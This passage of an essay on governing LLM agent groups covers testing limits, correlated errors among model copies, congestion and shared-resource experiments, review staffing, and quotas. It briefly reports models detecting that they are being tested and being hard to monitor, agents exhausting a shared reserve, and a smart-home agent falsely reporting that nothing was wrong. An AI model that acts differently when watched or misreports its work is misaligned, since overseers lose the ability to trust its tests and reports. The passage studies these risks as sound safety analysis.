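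Whether an AI agent has followed a norm may not be measurable. No instrument can measure whether an email misleads a customer or whether a code change is what its user wanted. A second AI system could review the email, but it would also be a learned system with its own errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail on the same inputs at the same time. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the email may therefore approve that agent's mistakes.

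### Testing on live data before allowing action

Open-loop tests suit speed signs because each decision is short and the next measurement arrives whether or not anyone posts the speed. They also produce a lot of data. The Nashville signs make about 5.8 million decisions a month, although many are nearly identical.

CAISO's agents suit this kind of test because they produce a report on an outage request, which engineers can compare with their own review of the same request. According to Latitude Media, the pilot began by testing each component separately, with plans to run them in parallel and then add them to the outage software step by step.

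An agent that carries out a task over many steps is harder to test without running the actions it proposes. If nobody runs a coding agent's command, the agent has no result on which to base a realistic next step. Testers can run the command in an isolated copy of the system, but this makes the test partly a simulation, and the copy may lack the other users and programs that the agent would affect.

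Long tasks also produce fewer test cases. If 3,000 independent tasks produce no harmful action, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that performs 100,000 tasks a day would cause about 100 harmful actions a day. This estimate assumes that the test tasks resemble the later ones, which is hard to ensure for an agent that accepts any request. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, finds that the field lacks a stable set of evaluation tasks.

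Changing an agent's instructions can invalidate an earlier test, because the instructions are effectively part of its software. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used an automatic method to improve their agents' instructions. For one of the best models, Qwen3.8-27B, the average charge left in the home's car battery after the power cut rose from 20% to 28%, but the share of critical demand met during the cut fell from 84% to 62%. A month-long test of every release, as in Nashville, is impractical if a company changes an agent's instructions several times a week.

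The speed-sign policy also behaves the same whether or not its output reaches a sign, because its inputs do not indicate which is the case. A language model can sometimes infer from its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Monitoring after release can catch some of what a test misses, but current methods are imperfect, and recent models are harder to monitor in some respects.

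### Copies that make the same choice

Synchronised reactions need no learning, as the data centres in Virginia showed, and language-model agents are prone to them too. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 copies of a GPT model repeatedly chose between two identical roads. If n of the N drivers chose a road, the trip took

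20 + 80 × n/N minutes

so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence, which warned that many drivers would see the message and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents now crowded onto the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 to 26 minutes by switching alone. Most stayed, often saying that others would switch. The pattern lasted for 100 rounds. Groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction as the GPT agents but did not settle on one road, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

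The same researchers tested whether accurate information would help. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine agents each had one job left to finish and one last chance to choose between two servers. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the group completes

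min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. Seven agents on A and two on B complete eight, but nine on A complete only six and leave B idle. The agents had evidence that A was working again after a failure, and most groups rushed to it. If each agent instead chose A with a probability of 74%, independently of the others, the group would complete 7.4 jobs on average.

The researchers also showed some agents a random number, without saying what it was for. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

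| Model | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

For the first two models, giving agents different numbers worked much as random delays do for car chargers. Sol's agents chose server A about equally often overall with shared and with different numbers, but agents with the same number tended to make the same choice, while those with different numbers spread out. The number had almost no effect on the other two models' choices, so whether this remedy works also depends on the model.

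Using several models would make identical errors less likely, but not by as much as one might hope. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies are then worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from three companies, but its measure exaggerates the similarity. It subtracts the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast, so two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

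Differences between agents help when they must spread across two servers, but can do harm when they must follow one convention. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment with two driving agents, one trained on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules, which call for pulling over to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

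### When agents drain a shared reserve

Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict, in which their goals differ. They also warn of collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of others. Their main criticism of current practice is that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will interact. As an example of conflict, they cite a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language models shared fisheries, pastures and a limit on pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

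Newer models still have this problem when the resource is scarce. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, simulated four homes that share an energy reserve, each run by a copy of the same model. The agents had to keep their own electricity on. They knew that drawing the reserve down heavily could reduce the energy available to everyone later, but they could not communicate. The reserve regains

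r × S × (1 − S/K)

kilowatt-hours each day, where S is its current level, K its capacity and r a growth rate. It recovers fastest when half full, and not at all when empty.

In the harshest setting, the four homes together needed 11 kWh a night, but the 60 kWh reserve could regain at most 9.17 kWh a day. The agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. A policy calculated with proper weight on later needs would have preserved the reserve. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the shortfall for a Gemini model but did not help the GPT or Grok models.

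In contrast to this result, four language-model agents with equal power kept a shared pool close to full for most of the game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). Scarcity probably explains much of the difference. The pool doubled after each round, up to a maximum, so the agents could take half of a full pool every time and it would refill. The energy agents also preserved their reserve when it could regain as much as they needed. The shared pool collapsed earlier and more often when some agents had more power than others.

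These experiments exclude some of what real agents could do, such as negotiating or asking their users for help, but they show that a model can give a sensible answer for one user while a group of its copies exceeds a shared limit. Of the four lessons, the one about copies carries over most directly, because it requires only that the agents be similar and react to the same information.

### Enough people for the worst hour

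During the San Francisco blackout, a robotaxi that needed help generally stopped and sent a request, so Waymo could at least count the requests. A general agent may not detect that it needs help. In one of the smart-home tests, an agent with four hours' warning of a power cut reported that nothing was wrong and did nothing. A company that based its staffing on the number of requests would not have counted that failure.

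Reviewing an agent's work can also take much longer than confirming that a traffic signal is dark. Suppose 1,000 coding agents each finish a change every two hours, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each one. That keeps 125 reviewers busy on an ordinary day. If a faulty update to shared software makes half of the agents ask for help at once, reviewers have another 125 hours of work.

Unlike a car in a traffic lane, most coding agents can wait without blocking others. A company can let work queue overnight, or run only as many agents as its staff can supervise. This makes the worst hour easier to manage for office software than for robotaxis. The advantage disappears if the agent is halfway through changing a phone network, or if a decision about the grid must be made within minutes.

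NLR (2025), a US national laboratory, lists floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, among the problems that eGridGPT, its assistant for grid operators, should help with. An assistant that summarises alarms would be most useful during such a flood, but operators would also have the least time to check whether the summary had left something out.

The agents' advice can save time only if people check less than they did before. According to Khuhro, CAISO receives about 700 new outage requests a day, which take around 40 hours of staff time, or about three and a half minutes each. Khuhro's panel recommended comparing the agents with conventional methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. But if reviewers look mainly at the requests that the agents flag, they will rarely find a problem that the agents missed.

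One alternative is to review the policy instead of each action. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked models to write a strategy in plain language and then turn it into a short program, which developers can read and test before using. This works for a game with two possible actions per round. An open-ended agent chooses its steps as it goes, so there may be no complete strategy to review in advance.

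### Narrow permissions and fixed quotas

Operators could apply the field's safeguards to a general agent by making it less general. They can give it five permitted commands instead of a full set of tools, so that its possible actions can again be listed. A quota on requests, money or energy also lets fixed code check part of the agent's vague duty to be considerate.

The energy experiment shows how a quota could help. If each home could draw at most 2.29 kWh a night, a quarter of 9.17 kWh, the reserve would stay half full, ignoring wear. Each home needs 2.75 kWh from the reserve, so the quota would leave it 0.46 kWh short, less than 5% of its total night-time demand. The agents avoided this shortfall at first but later lost the reserve entirely.

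Quotas also protect against users who prefer a greedy agent. Willis and colleagues simulated users who copied whichever agents earned the most. In larger groups, selfish agents took over and everyone ended up worse off. Willis and colleagues also note a real case in which programs collecting training data for language models overloaded some small code-hosting websites and took them offline. Those programs may have been simple downloaders rather than agents, but limiting each one's requests would have addressed the problem either way, provided that its owner could not start more copies.

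Code must enforce a quota, because an instruction may not be enough. In the server experiment, the researchers gave each agent a different random number, told those with a number below 0.22 to use server B and let the rest choose. This raised the average number of completed jobs for Claude Haiku 5.5 from 6.00 to 7.33. For GPT-6 Luna it lowered the average from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of the agents that could choose also chose B. The researchers then told all the other agents to use A. Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction exactly and completed an average of 7.46 jobs, but Luna did no better than before. A central program that knew there were nine jobs could have assigned seven to A and two to B.

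Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, also found that simple rules have an advantage when capacity is scarce. Seven devices competed for a resource that could serve C of them, and most of the groups used small, outdated language models to predict demand. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the devices, the best group was one whose devices each tried to use it with a fixed probability of C/7. With more capacity, the more sophisticated groups did better. The comparison favours the simple devices because the designer built the capacity into their rule, while the other devices did not have this information. Even so, by calculation, seven simple devices would overload a resource that could serve two in about 32% of rounds, whereas a fixed timetable would never overload it.

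The main objection to these restrictions is that they make agents less useful. A fixed quota wastes capacity when other agents are idle, as a fixed share does among car chargers. Narrow permissions reduce usefulness more, since people want general agents largely for tasks that nobody specified in advance. An agent limited to five commands cannot repair a fault that needs a sixth, and staff who keep running into that problem will be tempted to widen its permissions.

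Quotas also limit how much an agent does without restricting which actions it takes. The false report about the television plug took a single message, which any practical quota would have allowed. A quota can restore much of what made the field controllers manageable when the concern is the amount used, as with a server's capacity or an energy reserve. For a norm such as honesty, a quota mainly limits how often an agent can break the norm.
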